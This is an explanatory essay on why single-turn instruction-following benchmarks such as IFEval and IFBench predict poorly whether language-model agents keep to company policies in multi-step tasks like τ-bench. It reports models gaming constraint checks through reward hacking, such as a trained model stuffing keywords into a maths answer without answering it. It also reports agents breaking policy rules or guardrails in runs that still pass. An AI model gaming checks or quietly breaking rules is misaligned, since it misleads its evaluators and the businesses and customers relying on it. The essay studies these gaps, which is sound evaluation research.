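# Why single-turn instruction-following scores fail to predict policy adherence over many steps

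## Checking one response and checking a whole task

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out written instructions. One common way to measure it is a single-turn test, in which the model writes one response to one prompt and a grader looks at that response alone. The result is an instruction-following score, usually a percentage.

Companies also use language models as agents, which can take actions as well as write. An agent can look up an order, cancel a booking or issue a refund by writing a tool call, a structured request that another computer system carries out. A company that uses an agent to serve customers gives it a policy, a set of written rules about what the agent may do, when and in what order. Policy adherence means following every applicable rule at every step of the task, whether or not the customer gets what they wanted.

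Single-turn instruction following and policy adherence both require a model to do what a text asks. How well a single-turn score predicts adherence depends first on what each kind of test has a model do. IFEval (2023) is a standard single-turn test, and τ-bench ("tau-bench", 2024) is a standard test for agents that work under a policy.

### IFEval: a program reads one response

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) limited their test, IFEval, to verifiable constraints, which are requirements that a short program can check. They wanted to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and language model graders, which make mistakes. An instruction such as "write with a funny tone" is too vague for either to grade reliably. The 25 types of constraint in IFEval include the number of words or paragraphs, keywords to include or avoid,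 the language of the answer, capital letters, bullet points, a fixed closing phrase and the absence of commas.

The test has 541 prompts, each with one or more of these constraints. Zhou and colleagues started from simple requests, added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each, and used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words. They then had a model rephrase the prompts and edited the results by hand. Because of the filtering, the demands in an IFEval prompt are supposed to be compatible, which matters for the comparison with agents.

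One of the prompts asks for an email template that invites a group of participants to a meeting. The email must have at least 500 words, include the keywords "correlated" and "experiencing", and contain no commas. The three checks are a word count, a search for the two keywords and a search for a comma. If a model writes a 505-word email with both keywords and no commas, but begins its response with "Sure, here is the template you asked for:", it passes the first two checks and fails the third because of the comma after "Sure".

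How much the missed constraint lowers the model's score depends on what is counted. Accuracy per instruction is the share of all constraints in the test that the responses satisfy, so the email adds two successes out of three. Accuracy per prompt is the share of prompts whose constraints are all satisfied, so the email counts as a failure.

Both figures so far are strict scores. A strict check can fail a response over a minor detail, such as asterisks that bold a required closing phrase, so Zhou and colleagues also compute a loose score. The program makes eight versions of the response: the original and every version produced by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. A constraint counts as satisfied if any version passes. In the email example, removing the first line removes the only comma, but it also removes eight words and leaves 497, which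 is too few. The word count still passes on the original version, so the response passes all three constraints loosely although no single version satisfies all three. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring lets some failures through, and they treat it as a complement to the strict score.

Each model therefore has four scores. GPT-4, tested in November 2023, satisfied 83.6% of constraints and 76.9% of prompts on strict scoring, and 85.4% and 79.3% on loose scoring. For Google's smaller PaLM 2 S, the four scores ranged from 43.1% to 59.1% on the same set of responses. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the test in a collection from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the average of all four as its final accuracy. An "IFEval score" without further detail could be any of the four or their average. Only on the per-prompt scores must a model satisfy every constraint in a prompt to get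 credit, which is the closest the test comes to what a policy requires.

### τ-bench: a program compares two databases

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two small businesses, a shop and an airline. The airline has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and is the setting for 50 tasks. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, with 115 tasks. The agent can read and change database records only through tools, such as one that cancels a reservation. The state is the contents of the records at a given moment. The trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one attempt at a task.

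The agent gets the policy as a document before the conversation starts. The tools enforce some of its rules. For example, if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules depend entirely on the agent. According to the airline policy, the tools do not check the rules for changing and cancelling flights, so the agent must check them before calling the tool.

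A second language model plays the customer. This simulated user follows an instruction, hidden from the agent, that specifies who the customer is, what they want and what they prefer if they cannot have it. The user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The conversation ends when the user ends it or after 30 agent actions, counting both tool calls and messages. Because the simulated user's wording varies between runs, Yao and colleagues repeat each task and also report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts.

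When the conversation ends, a program computes a reward of 0 or 1 as the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. This works only if there is exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues repeatedly tested and rewrote the hidden instructions until they found no ambiguity left. The second factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the user needed. In one shop task, the customer wants to know how much money two options would save, and the program searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". IFEval uses the same kind of keyword check but has no equivalent of the database comparison.

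The conference version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design with an airline task. The customer wants to change their most recent reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that is impossible, they want to cancel and rebook. The agent's policy sets the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. It prohibits changing basic economy tickets at all and cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking.

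The customer first asks for the change. The agent can't tell the ticket type from the request, so it has to look up the reservation. The ticket is basic economy, booked at 6 p.m. on 14 May. The policy doesn't allow the change on a basic economy ticket, but it still permits a cancellation because the booking is 21 hours old. The agent explains this, offers to cancel the reservation and book a new one, and asks whether the customer agrees. The customer agrees only to the cancellation, so the agent calls the cancellation tool, and the reservation's status in the database becomes "cancelled".

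The correct response depends on details outside the customer's request. If the same conversation had taken place at 7 p.m., the agent would also have had to refuse the cancellation, unless an exception such as valid travel insurance applied. If the customer had held a business ticket, the agent could have cancelled at any time but still could not have made the change, because the full policy, which Yao and colleagues print in an appendix, forbids changing the destination of an existing reservation. An agent that considered only the basic economy rule would correctly refuse the change in this conversation but give the wrong answer to a customer with an economy ticket.

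*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the original test by giving the simulated user its own tools. In March 2026 Sierra, the company that made the original, released *τ³-Bench*, which added voice calls and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The best agent of 2024 completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. According to Sierra, text agents with reasoning reached about 85% on customer-service tasks by the time of *τ³-Bench*.

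### The same contrast in symbols

A constraint check is a function v(x, r) that takes the prompt x and the response r and returns 1 or 0. Most of IFEval's checks need only the response and a number or word from the prompt, but the check that the model repeated the request word for word needs the full prompt. A response passes the whole prompt when every check returns 1. The prompt does not change while the model writes, and the response does not affect later prompts.

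A policy rule is a condition c(aₜ, sₜ, hₜ) that also has the value 1 or 0, but it takes different inputs. The action aₜ is the tool call or message the agent proposes at step t, the state sₜ contains the records, and the history hₜ is everything that has happened in the trajectory so far. An opportunity is a step at which the rule applies and the agent can keep it or break it. Policy adherence requires c(aₜ, sₜ, hₜ) = 1 for every rule at each of its opportunities. Rules that require the agent to do something, such as ask whether a customer wants travel insurance, fit this form if we attach them to the action that must come afterward, in this case the booking.

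Engineers who build software to enforce policies have arrived at much the same form. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs, using evidence from the current state and a record of earlier events. It allows the call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all the information needed for the decision is available. Sankar and colleagues point out that a well-formed call can still violate the policy, and that many rules can't be expressed in terms of the current state alone. *Sapien* (2026) defines a policy as a set of allowed sequences of tool calls. A new call may go ahead only if the calls so far, with this one added, could still be the beginning of an allowed sequence. Barres and colleagues count the history as part of the state. The three versions represent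 history differently, but in all of them the correctness of an action can depend on what came before it.

The rules in τ-bench's airline policy vary in how much they need:

| Rule in the airline policy | What a checker must know |
|---|---|
| Make one tool call at a time, with no message alongside it | The action alone |
| Book at most five passengers on one reservation | The contents of the tool call |
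| Do not change the flights on a basic economy ticket | The call and the reservation record |
| Cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, and later only under certain conditions | The call, the record and the current time |
| List the details and get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking | The call and the conversation so far |
| Offer compensation only to eligible customers who complain and ask for it | The offer, the customer's records and the conversation so far |

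The top two rows closely resemble IFEval's constraints. A program could check them on a single output, and a model that is good at bullet points and word limits might well be good at them too. A constraint check is a special case of a policy rule, with one step, no history and every relevant fact in the prompt, so we should expect some overlap between the two abilities. Performance on this special case is not informative about the lower rows.

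Sankar and colleagues give a rough idea of the proportions. When they ran five mostly small Qwen models on τ²-bench, their monitor stopped 1,702 calls. 551 of these did not fit the agent's tool interface, for example because the agent tried to use one of the customer's tools. The others conflicted with the state of the records, came in the wrong order, exceeded the agent's authority or were prohibited outright. A check on form alone would have missed most of the stopped calls.

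τ-bench's reward is not the adherence condition either. It looks at the final state and at the agent's messages, whereas adherence is a condition on every step that led there. An agent that cancelled the basic economy ticket without waiting for a "yes" would leave exactly the same database behind. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and both *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) and *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found rule violations in trajectories that had passed.

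### What a policy task adds

A model carrying out a task under a policy has more chances to break a rule than it does in a single-turn test. It also has to remember the rule, work with records that change, and deal with a user who may want something the rule forbids.

IFEval checks each constraint once per response. In the airline task, the rule allowing only one tool call at a time applies at every step, potentially 30 times in one conversation, and the rule about consent applies before every change to a booking. A single lapse breaks adherence, however many times the agent followed the rule before.

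An agent's task also demands more of its memory. An IFEval constraint usually sits in a prompt of a few sentences, and the model starts its response right after reading it. An agent first reads pages of policy, then accumulates the customer's messages, its own replies and long database records. A rule from the first page may not matter until the last few steps. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) note in *LedgerAgent* that an agent usually gets its rules before it has fetched the records that determine which of them apply. The agent therefore cannot decide at the start which rules to keep in mind.

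The records also change, often because of the agent's own actions. Yao and colleagues show a run in which a customer wanted to exchange two items from one delivered order, a keyboard and a thermostat. The shop's policy allowed one exchange call per order and required the agent to collect all the items first. The agent, running on GPT-4o, made the call for the keyboard only. That call changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", so when the agent tried to exchange the thermostat, the tool rejected the call because the order was no longer "delivered". The agent then transferred the customer to a human with a note that wrongly gave the status as "delivered", as it had been a few messages earlier.

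Finally, the user's relation to the rules differs. In IFEval, the same person asks for the email and for no commas in it, and Zhou and colleagues tried to remove prompts whose demands clashed. In τ-bench, the company writes the rules, and the customer may want something they forbid. The airline policy instructs the agent to deny such requests. This was easy with the customer who had the basic economy ticket, because their hidden instruction included a second choice that the policy happened to allow, but a customer without one has a reason to keep asking.

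## How well single-turn scores predict agent results

A single-turn score could be a good predictor of results on policy tasks, even though those tasks require a lot that a single-turn test leaves out. Two very different tests will rank models alike if the same models do well on both.

Single-turn scores, such as those from IFEval, are fairly good at ordering models that differ widely in ability. An airline choosing between two such models for its customer service agent could use the scores to predict which will do better. The scores are a poor guide to how often the agent will break the airline's policy. There is also little sign that they add much to what other tests, such as science and coding questions, already measure.

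### Putting models in order

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated it for pairs of AI tests in its database, using only tests that had at least five models in common with each of the others. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for tests from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests from different categories. A correlation of 0.7 between IFEval and an agent test would therefore be typical of any two language model tests.

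Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, come closer to the comparison we need. They took the scores of 156 models on ten tests from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models. One of the ten is IFBench, a newer single-turn test with 58 types of verifiable constraint, chosen to be unlike the familiar ones. Another is a version of τ-bench. (The paper labels it τ-bench but cites the τ²-Bench paper.)

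Haznitrama and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. They needed only one, which they call general capability, to account for 75% of the variation in scores. IFBench's correlation with general capability, called its loading, is 0.861, and τ-bench's is 0.818.

If IFBench and τ-bench have only general capability in common, the correlation between their scores is the product of their loadings on it, 0.861 × 0.818 = 0.70. If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, then for two of the models picked at random, the one with the higher IFBench score also has the higher τ-bench score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

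This is the most direct estimate in the studies discussed here, but it is still indirect because it comes from the loadings rather than from comparing the two sets of scores model by model. The τ-bench score also counts completed tasks, which can include tasks where the agent broke a rule along the way. None of these studies correlates IFEval or IFBench scores with policy adherence itself.

### Why the order is less reliable among similar models

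The 75% figure applies to two models from a very mixed group. Epoch AI cautions that including a wide range of models raises correlations. One test in its database covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. A company choosing an agent is more likely to compare models from the same year.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared IFEval and IFBench with *IFMTBench*, their test of whether a model follows instructions while it translates, such as using the terms in a glossary, leaving the structure of a web page intact or keeping to a formal tone. They ran 15 models on all three tests, from one with 0.8 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over all 15, the rank correlation with IFMTBench was 0.92 for IFEval and 0.87 for IFBench. Among the eight best models on IFMTBench, the correlations fell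 to 0.65 and 0.55, and neither was statistically significant. Among the open models, for example, Gemma 4 31B ranked first on IFEval but fourth on IFMTBench, while Hy-MT2 7B rose from fifth on IFEval to second on IFMTBench.

Sun and colleagues conclude that general instruction-following tests stop being reliable predictors just where the ranking matters. That is true, but the drop doesn't mean that the tests measure something different in strong models. A correlation compares the differences between models with the scatter around the trend. If we leave out the weak models, the differences shrink and the scatter stays about the same, so the correlation falls. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and there is a standard formula for its effect:

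r′ = k·r / √(1 − r² + k²·r²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group and r′ is the correlation in the narrower one. The factor k is the standard deviation of scores in the narrower group divided by the standard deviation in the full group, both on the test used to pick the narrower group. If r is 0.92 and the standard deviation halves, k is 0.5. The numerator is then 0.46, the denominator is √(0.1536 + 0.2116) = 0.604, and r′ is about 0.76. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes a linear correlation with even scatter and the 0.92 is a rank correlation.

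We can check the formula on the scores that Sun and colleagues publish. The linear correlation between IFEval and IFMTBench is 0.96 for all 15 models and 0.69 for the top eight. The standard deviation of the IFMTBench scores falls from 16.4 points to 5.0, so k is 0.30, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.74. Most of the drop therefore comes from leaving out the weak models. The two lowest-scoring models account for about 70% of the covariance between the two benchmarks across all 15 models. One of them, Qwen3.5 0.8B, had the lowest score on both, with 55% on IFEval and 28% on IFMTBench.

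The same thing would happen with IFBench and τ-bench if the spread of scores halved. Their implied correlation would fall from 0.70 to 0.44, and a company that chose the model with the higher IFBench score would get the better agent about 65% of the time. IFMTBench is itself a single-turn test of instruction following, so strong models are hard to rank even without agent tasks.

### Estimating how often an agent succeeds

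Even a high correlation between IFEval scores and agent success rates isn't enough to predict an agent's success rate from its score. If every agent completed half as many tasks, the correlation would not change. We also need to know which success rate corresponds to each score, and that depends on the agent test.

Even two single-turn tests can give different results for the same model. Sun and colleagues report the same IFEval score, 89.80%, for Hy-MT2 A3B and Gemma 4 A4B. On IFMTBench items with a single constraint, Hy-MT2 A3B scored 91.94% and Gemma 4 A4B scored 83.17%, which is about twice as far from a perfect score.

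The gap is larger with agents. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an overall ranking, its Intelligence Index, which until June 2026 included both IFBench and the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench "due to saturation", explaining that it no longer separated the leading models well enough. In the same update it replaced the telecom tasks with τ³-Banking, the bank tasks from τ³-Bench. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page and Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* page list these leaders:

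| Test | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Grok 4.3, 83.3% | Grok 4.20, 82.9% | MiniMax-M3, 82.9% |
| τ³-Banking | Qwen3.8 Max, 51.3% | Grok 4.6, 50.7% | Muse Spark 1.3, 50.5% |

The table compares the best results on each test, but the two rows have no models in common, so it doesn't show how any one model did on both. None of the three IFBench leaders is in the top three on τ³-Banking, so any of them that took that test scored 50.5% or less.

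The top row also shows that IFBench is saturated in the sense that the best models score almost the same, with only 0.4 points between first and third, even though they still fail about one prompt in six. This is restriction of range again, and with so little spread at the top, the test can't do much to predict which of the top models is the better agent.

Leading agents have scored well above the best IFBench result on one customer-service test and far below it on another, so the 30-point gap does not apply to agents generally. On the older telecom tasks, Artificial Analysis measured 93% for the model Kimi K2 Thinking, according to an announcement that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. In the banking test, where they scored lower, agents have to search a large collection of documents for the rules before they can apply them. Grading errors can also affect scores. Artificial Analysis (2026)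 moved to a new version of τ³-Banking on 6 August to fix errors in how it graded agents that recover from a setback.

In September, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office tasks from the software company Zapier. The agent works across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Slack. The new tasks cover a wider range of work, and they are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

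The new test comes closer to measuring adherence because it separates objectives from guardrails. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines an objective as something the agent must make true, and a guardrail as something true at the start that the agent must keep true. For example, an objective might be that a customer's invoice has gone out, and a guardrail that no other customer's record has changed. A task's score is the share of objectives completed, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks any guardrail.

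OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 68.5%. It completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of tasks, so the other 26.9 points came from tasks it partly completed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 32.1% of tasks and its Claude Opus 5 completed 28.3%. A task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail, so GPT-6 Astra can have broken one in at most 31.5% of tasks. The true rate could be far lower, because unfinished work and technical errors also lower the score.

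As in τ-bench, a program checks the final records, so an agent could break a rule and undo the damage without losing points. Even so, the average score, the rate of full completion and the upper limit on violations are quite different figures for the same agent on the same tasks, and an IFBench score doesn't correspond to any one of them.

### What the score adds to general capability

Instruction-following scores are worth looking at if a company has no other information about two models. But developers usually publish results on dozens of tests, so the instruction-following score is useful only if it reveals something about the agent that the other results don't.

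The factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues gives us a way to think about this. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.70 between IFBench and τ-bench. IFBench has something of its own to add only if the actual correlation is higher than that, for example because both tests reward care in reading instructions. But a single factor was enough to describe all ten tests, so the analysis gives no sign of such an extra link. If general capability is the whole connection, the best predictor of τ-bench is whichever test measures general capability best, and that isn't IFBench:

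| Test | What the model has to do | Loading | Implied correlation with τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 0.77 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming problems | 0.926 | 0.76 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 0.870 | 0.71 |
| IFBench | Satisfy verifiable constraints in one response | 0.861 | 0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 | 0.68 |
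| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 0.768 | 0.63 |

On these figures, a test of physics, chemistry and biology predicts success in customer service slightly better than a test of instruction following. The differences are small, so I would not rely much on the exact order. Terminal-Bench and τ-bench both test agents, so one might expect them to have more in common than τ-bench and a science test. A one-factor model cannot represent a link specific to those two tests. It could also miss a skill that only IFBench and τ-bench share, since the ten tests include only one of each kind.

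Like IFBench, GPQA Diamond is saturated for strong models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the index on 4 September for that reason.

Some evidence suggests that agents need more than general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in a larger collection of tests. The main pattern is again general capability, which accounts for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker pattern separates tests of agents, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, from tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that stand out most on the agent side are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. This second pattern is barely distinguishable from chance. If it is real, two models with the same general capability can differ as agents, and a test that mostly reflects general capability won't reveal the difference.

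Epoch AI offers two explanations for why general capability dominates. There may be one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything, or there may be many separate abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them. The scores look much the same either way. But if there is one ability, a model that gets better at IFEval should also get better at following a policy. If the abilities are separate, a developer could raise a model's IFEval score by training it on verifiable constraints without making it a better agent, and the old correlation would no longer apply to that model.

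Epoch AI considers the second pattern weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models are not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also notes that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if one ability carried over to everything.

### Predicting agent scores from many tests

Two recent projects show that cheap tests can still predict quite accurately how agents perform if we use enough of them.

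In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) set out to replace expensive agent tests with a small set of cheap questions. One task in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs real software, costs about $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas one IFEval prompt costs about 0.6 cents. Song and colleagues collected nearly 60,000 questions from 19 tests that don't involve agents, including IFEval and tests of mathematics, coding, planning and the format of tool calls. They also had the scores of 14 models on four agent tests: two versions of SWE-bench; SWT-Bench, where agents write software tests; and GAIA, which has questions that require tools and web searches.

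The method first selects useful questions. It looks for questions where the models that answer correctly also tend to have high agent scores, and gives extra weight to some that capture the main differences between models across the whole collection. It then fits a formula of the form

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_C·x_C

where ŷ is the predicted agent score, each x is the model's result on one of the C selected questions, and each w is a weight. The weights are those that best reproduce the agent scores already known. To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted the formula on the others and predicted the agent score of the missing model.

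The predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average. Their rank correlation with the real scores was above 0.80, and they identified the better of two models about 85% of the time. The predictions required around 100 questions per agent test and cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 tests. Only 23% of the model-test pairs had a score, and their method, BenchPress, estimates the rest. The tests include IFEval, IFBench, and the airline and retail tasks from both τ-bench and τ²-Bench, so the project covers agents that work under a policy.

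BenchPress adjusts the scores so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more, and then estimates each missing one as a sum:

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + test's offset + correction

The model's offset is how far it usually scores above or below average, and the test's offset is how easy or hard the test is. The correction uses two hidden factors to account for models that are unusually good or bad at certain kinds of test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors gave better predictions than one or three. The main pattern in the completed scores is again general capability, and the next one separates subject areas.

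BenchPress predicted a hidden half of each model's known scores with a median error of 4.6 points. In another test, on 27 models, it used only data from before each model's release, plus five known scores for the new model, and the median error was 4.83 points.

So scores from ordinary tests do contain a good deal of information about agents, but a single IFEval score leaves out much of what PACE and BenchPress use. They combine results from many areas, so a model's strengths in coding or search can count separately. More importantly, they start from other models' known scores on the agent test itself, which lets them estimate how high a model will score. BenchPress can lower its prediction for a test that other models found hard, but a model's IFEval score is the same whether the agent will face telecom or banking tasks.

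Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the five tests that best predict all the others, and none of the five measures instruction following. The five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test), Codeforces (competitive programming) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles), which together reduced the median error to 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five, made up of science, knowledge, coding and mathematics tests, also leaves out instruction following. The choice of tests partly reflects which scores developers publish. However, it fits with the factor analysis, where IFBench was a decent measure of general capability but not the best.

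The accuracy of such predictions also depends on the method. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reports a separate experiment that tested other methods on the BenchPress scores, with up to 15 known scores per model. Kernel ridge regression, a standard technique, did little better than guessing the average score on each test. The paper's own model had about a quarter less error than kernel ridge regression.

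These methods don't yet directly predict whether an agent will follow an airline's policy. None of the four agent tests in PACE gives the agent a company's policy or a customer who asks for something the policy forbids. BenchPress includes such tests, but it scores them by the share of tasks completed. An error of 4.6 points is small when models' scores range from 20% to 90%, but large when estimating how often an agent breaks a rule. If the true rate is 5%, an error of that size could make the agent seem to break the rule almost never or about twice as often as it does. The same methods could in principle predict adherence if someone first measured it for a good number of agents.

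## What a passed constraint check shows

A model passes an IFEval check when its response satisfies the constraint. This doesn't establish that the model would also follow the rules in a company's policy, because it can pass if its developer trained it on that type of constraint, or if it would have written the same thing without the instruction. When the instruction is about an agent's actions, a check on the text can't confirm that the agent did what its message describes.

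### Training on the constraints in the test

IFEval's list of 25 constraint types is public, so a developer can generate thousands of prompts with the same types and train a model on them. The technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes doing this with constraints from IFEval's list.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench to test how well models follow constraints they have not practised. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as requiring two statements for every question in the response. The underlying requests come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so models are unlikely to have seen those either. At the time, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while much larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

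Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they have learned its 25 constraint types better than the general skill. The gap between the two scores doesn't prove this by itself, because the team also chose the new constraints to be difficult. Keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions is probably harder than avoiding commas, however much a model has been trained on either.

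The training experiments are better evidence, because they change what a model is trained on and keep the test the same. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a program checks each one, and training makes the responses that satisfy more constraints more likely. The training constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.

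In one experiment, the team changed only the numbers in the constraints between training and testing. A model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. In another experiment, the team trained models on all 29 new constraint types and varied how many IFEval types they added. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many were added. Part of what a model gains from this training is therefore specific to the constraints it trained on, and even to the numbers in them.

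The main experiment used TÜLU 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues report that its IFEval score rose from 82.4% to 92.2%, but the 82.4% is the score of the finished TÜLU model, and the training started from an earlier version that scored 81.1%. The table shows both versions and two other models the team trained. AlpacaEval tests general answer quality by having a language model compare answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model.

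| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU, version before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| TÜLU, finished model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| TÜLU after constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| TÜLU trained on constraints and answer quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base model after constraint training | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

Constraint training improved TÜLU even on constraints that were not in its training data. Its failure rate on IFBench fell by about a quarter, from 74.5% to 55.4%. On IFEval, where the training covered every constraint type, it fell by nearly 60%, from 18.9% to 7.8%.

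Training lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12 points. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. The prompt is a mathematics problem that asks what price reduction would maximise a flower shop's profit. It also asks for at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model repeated "interview" and the keywords in bold, over and over. A program that counts words and searches for keywords would accept this response, although it doesn't mention a price.

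To see whether the problem was general, the team removed the constraints from the test prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered what was left. It rated the responses from before the training higher on both IFEval and IFBench.

The Qwen model in the last row is an extreme case. It has the best IFBench score in the table but solved only 15.3% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for TÜLU after constraint training. It started as a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, so no company would use it for customer service. Still, it scored high on instruction following without the general capability behind the correlation between IFBench and τ-bench.

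As a partial remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rates the whole response. A response that satisfied constraints got an extra point if its rating was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared.

Other researchers have found the same trade-off. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions tend to satisfy constraints well but give poor answers. It also points out that several developers' technical reports measure instruction following only by the share of IFBench constraints satisfied, which doesn't reveal how poor the answers are.

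Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, attribute it to using the same simple constraints both to test models and to reward them in training. In their own test, a model drafts a document from an outline, with constraints that apply only to certain sections. They score the document itself as well as whether it meets the constraints, so a response like the one about the flower shop would lose points.

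### Higher scores since 2025

The best models now score about 83% on IFBench. Some of this progress comes from targeted training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, includes a stage of reinforcement learning on instruction following. In that stage, the model's IFEval score rose from 90.5% to 94.5% and its IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%.

A high IFBench score is also harder to interpret than it was in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes the test's 58 constraints as "out-of-domain", meaning unlike those in training. That was true when the test came out, but Pyatkin and colleagues published the code that checks the constraints, so a developer could now train on them as easily as on IFEval's. We can't tell from the score whether a developer has done so.

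The model in *Rufus-Air* improved on more than checkable constraints. In the same training stage, its score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, rose from 31.1% to 55.8%. Its science score rose by about three points and its mathematics score fell by about one. But prompts with several checkable constraints were only one of the two kinds of training data in this stage, so we can't attribute the MultiChallenge gain to them alone.

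Pyatkin and colleagues also tested their models on short conversations in which the model answers a request and the user then asks it to rewrite the answer to satisfy a constraint. A Qwen model trained only on single prompts satisfied 71.7% of the new constraints, slightly more than the 68.6% satisfied by a version trained on such conversations. So training on single prompts can carry over to a conversation. However, the constraint in this test comes in the last message, right before the response that the program checks, whereas an agent's policy comes at the start.

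The most useful experiment here would run an agent on τ-bench before and after constraint training. Pyatkin and colleagues looked for side effects on chat, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, but not on agent tasks. The *Rufus-Air* results for this stage don't include a policy test either. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) comes closer. It trains small models to follow instructions, raising IFEval scores by up to 21.6 points, and also tests models on AgentIF, whose instructions come from agent applications. But AgentIF doesn't test whether an agent keeps to a policy while it changes a customer's records.

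Without such an experiment, we don't know whether the rise in IFEval and IFBench scores has made agents better at following policies. It could have helped, since some policy rules are very similar to IFEval's constraints, or done harm if the model learned to favour whatever a program can easily check, as TÜLU did with the flower shop.

### Passing without following the rule

Suppose a company tells its coding agent to run the tests after every change. If the agent always does this anyway, it would pass every check even without the rule, so passing doesn't show whether it follows instructions.

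A simple model makes this more precise. Let d be the chance that an agent satisfies a rule by default, when nobody has given it the rule. Let c be the chance that the agent acts on the rule once it has it. If it doesn't act on the rule, it falls back on its default behaviour. The pass rate p is then

p = c + (1 − c)·d

and solving for c gives

c = (p − d) / (1 − d)

An agent can pass the checks for two rules equally often but act on one rule far more reliably than the other. Suppose it passes each check 90% of the time. If its default behavior already satisfies the first rule 85% of the time, then c = 0.05 / 0.15, or about 33%. If its default behavior satisfies the second rule only 10% of the time, then c = 0.80 / 0.90, or about 89%.

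A model asked for a 500-word email will almost never leave out every comma by chance, so a pass on IFEval's no-comma constraint is good evidence that the model followed it. A pass on a minimum number of sentences is weaker evidence, because a model that tends to write long answers will often reach the minimum anyway. The IFEval score counts both kinds of pass equally.

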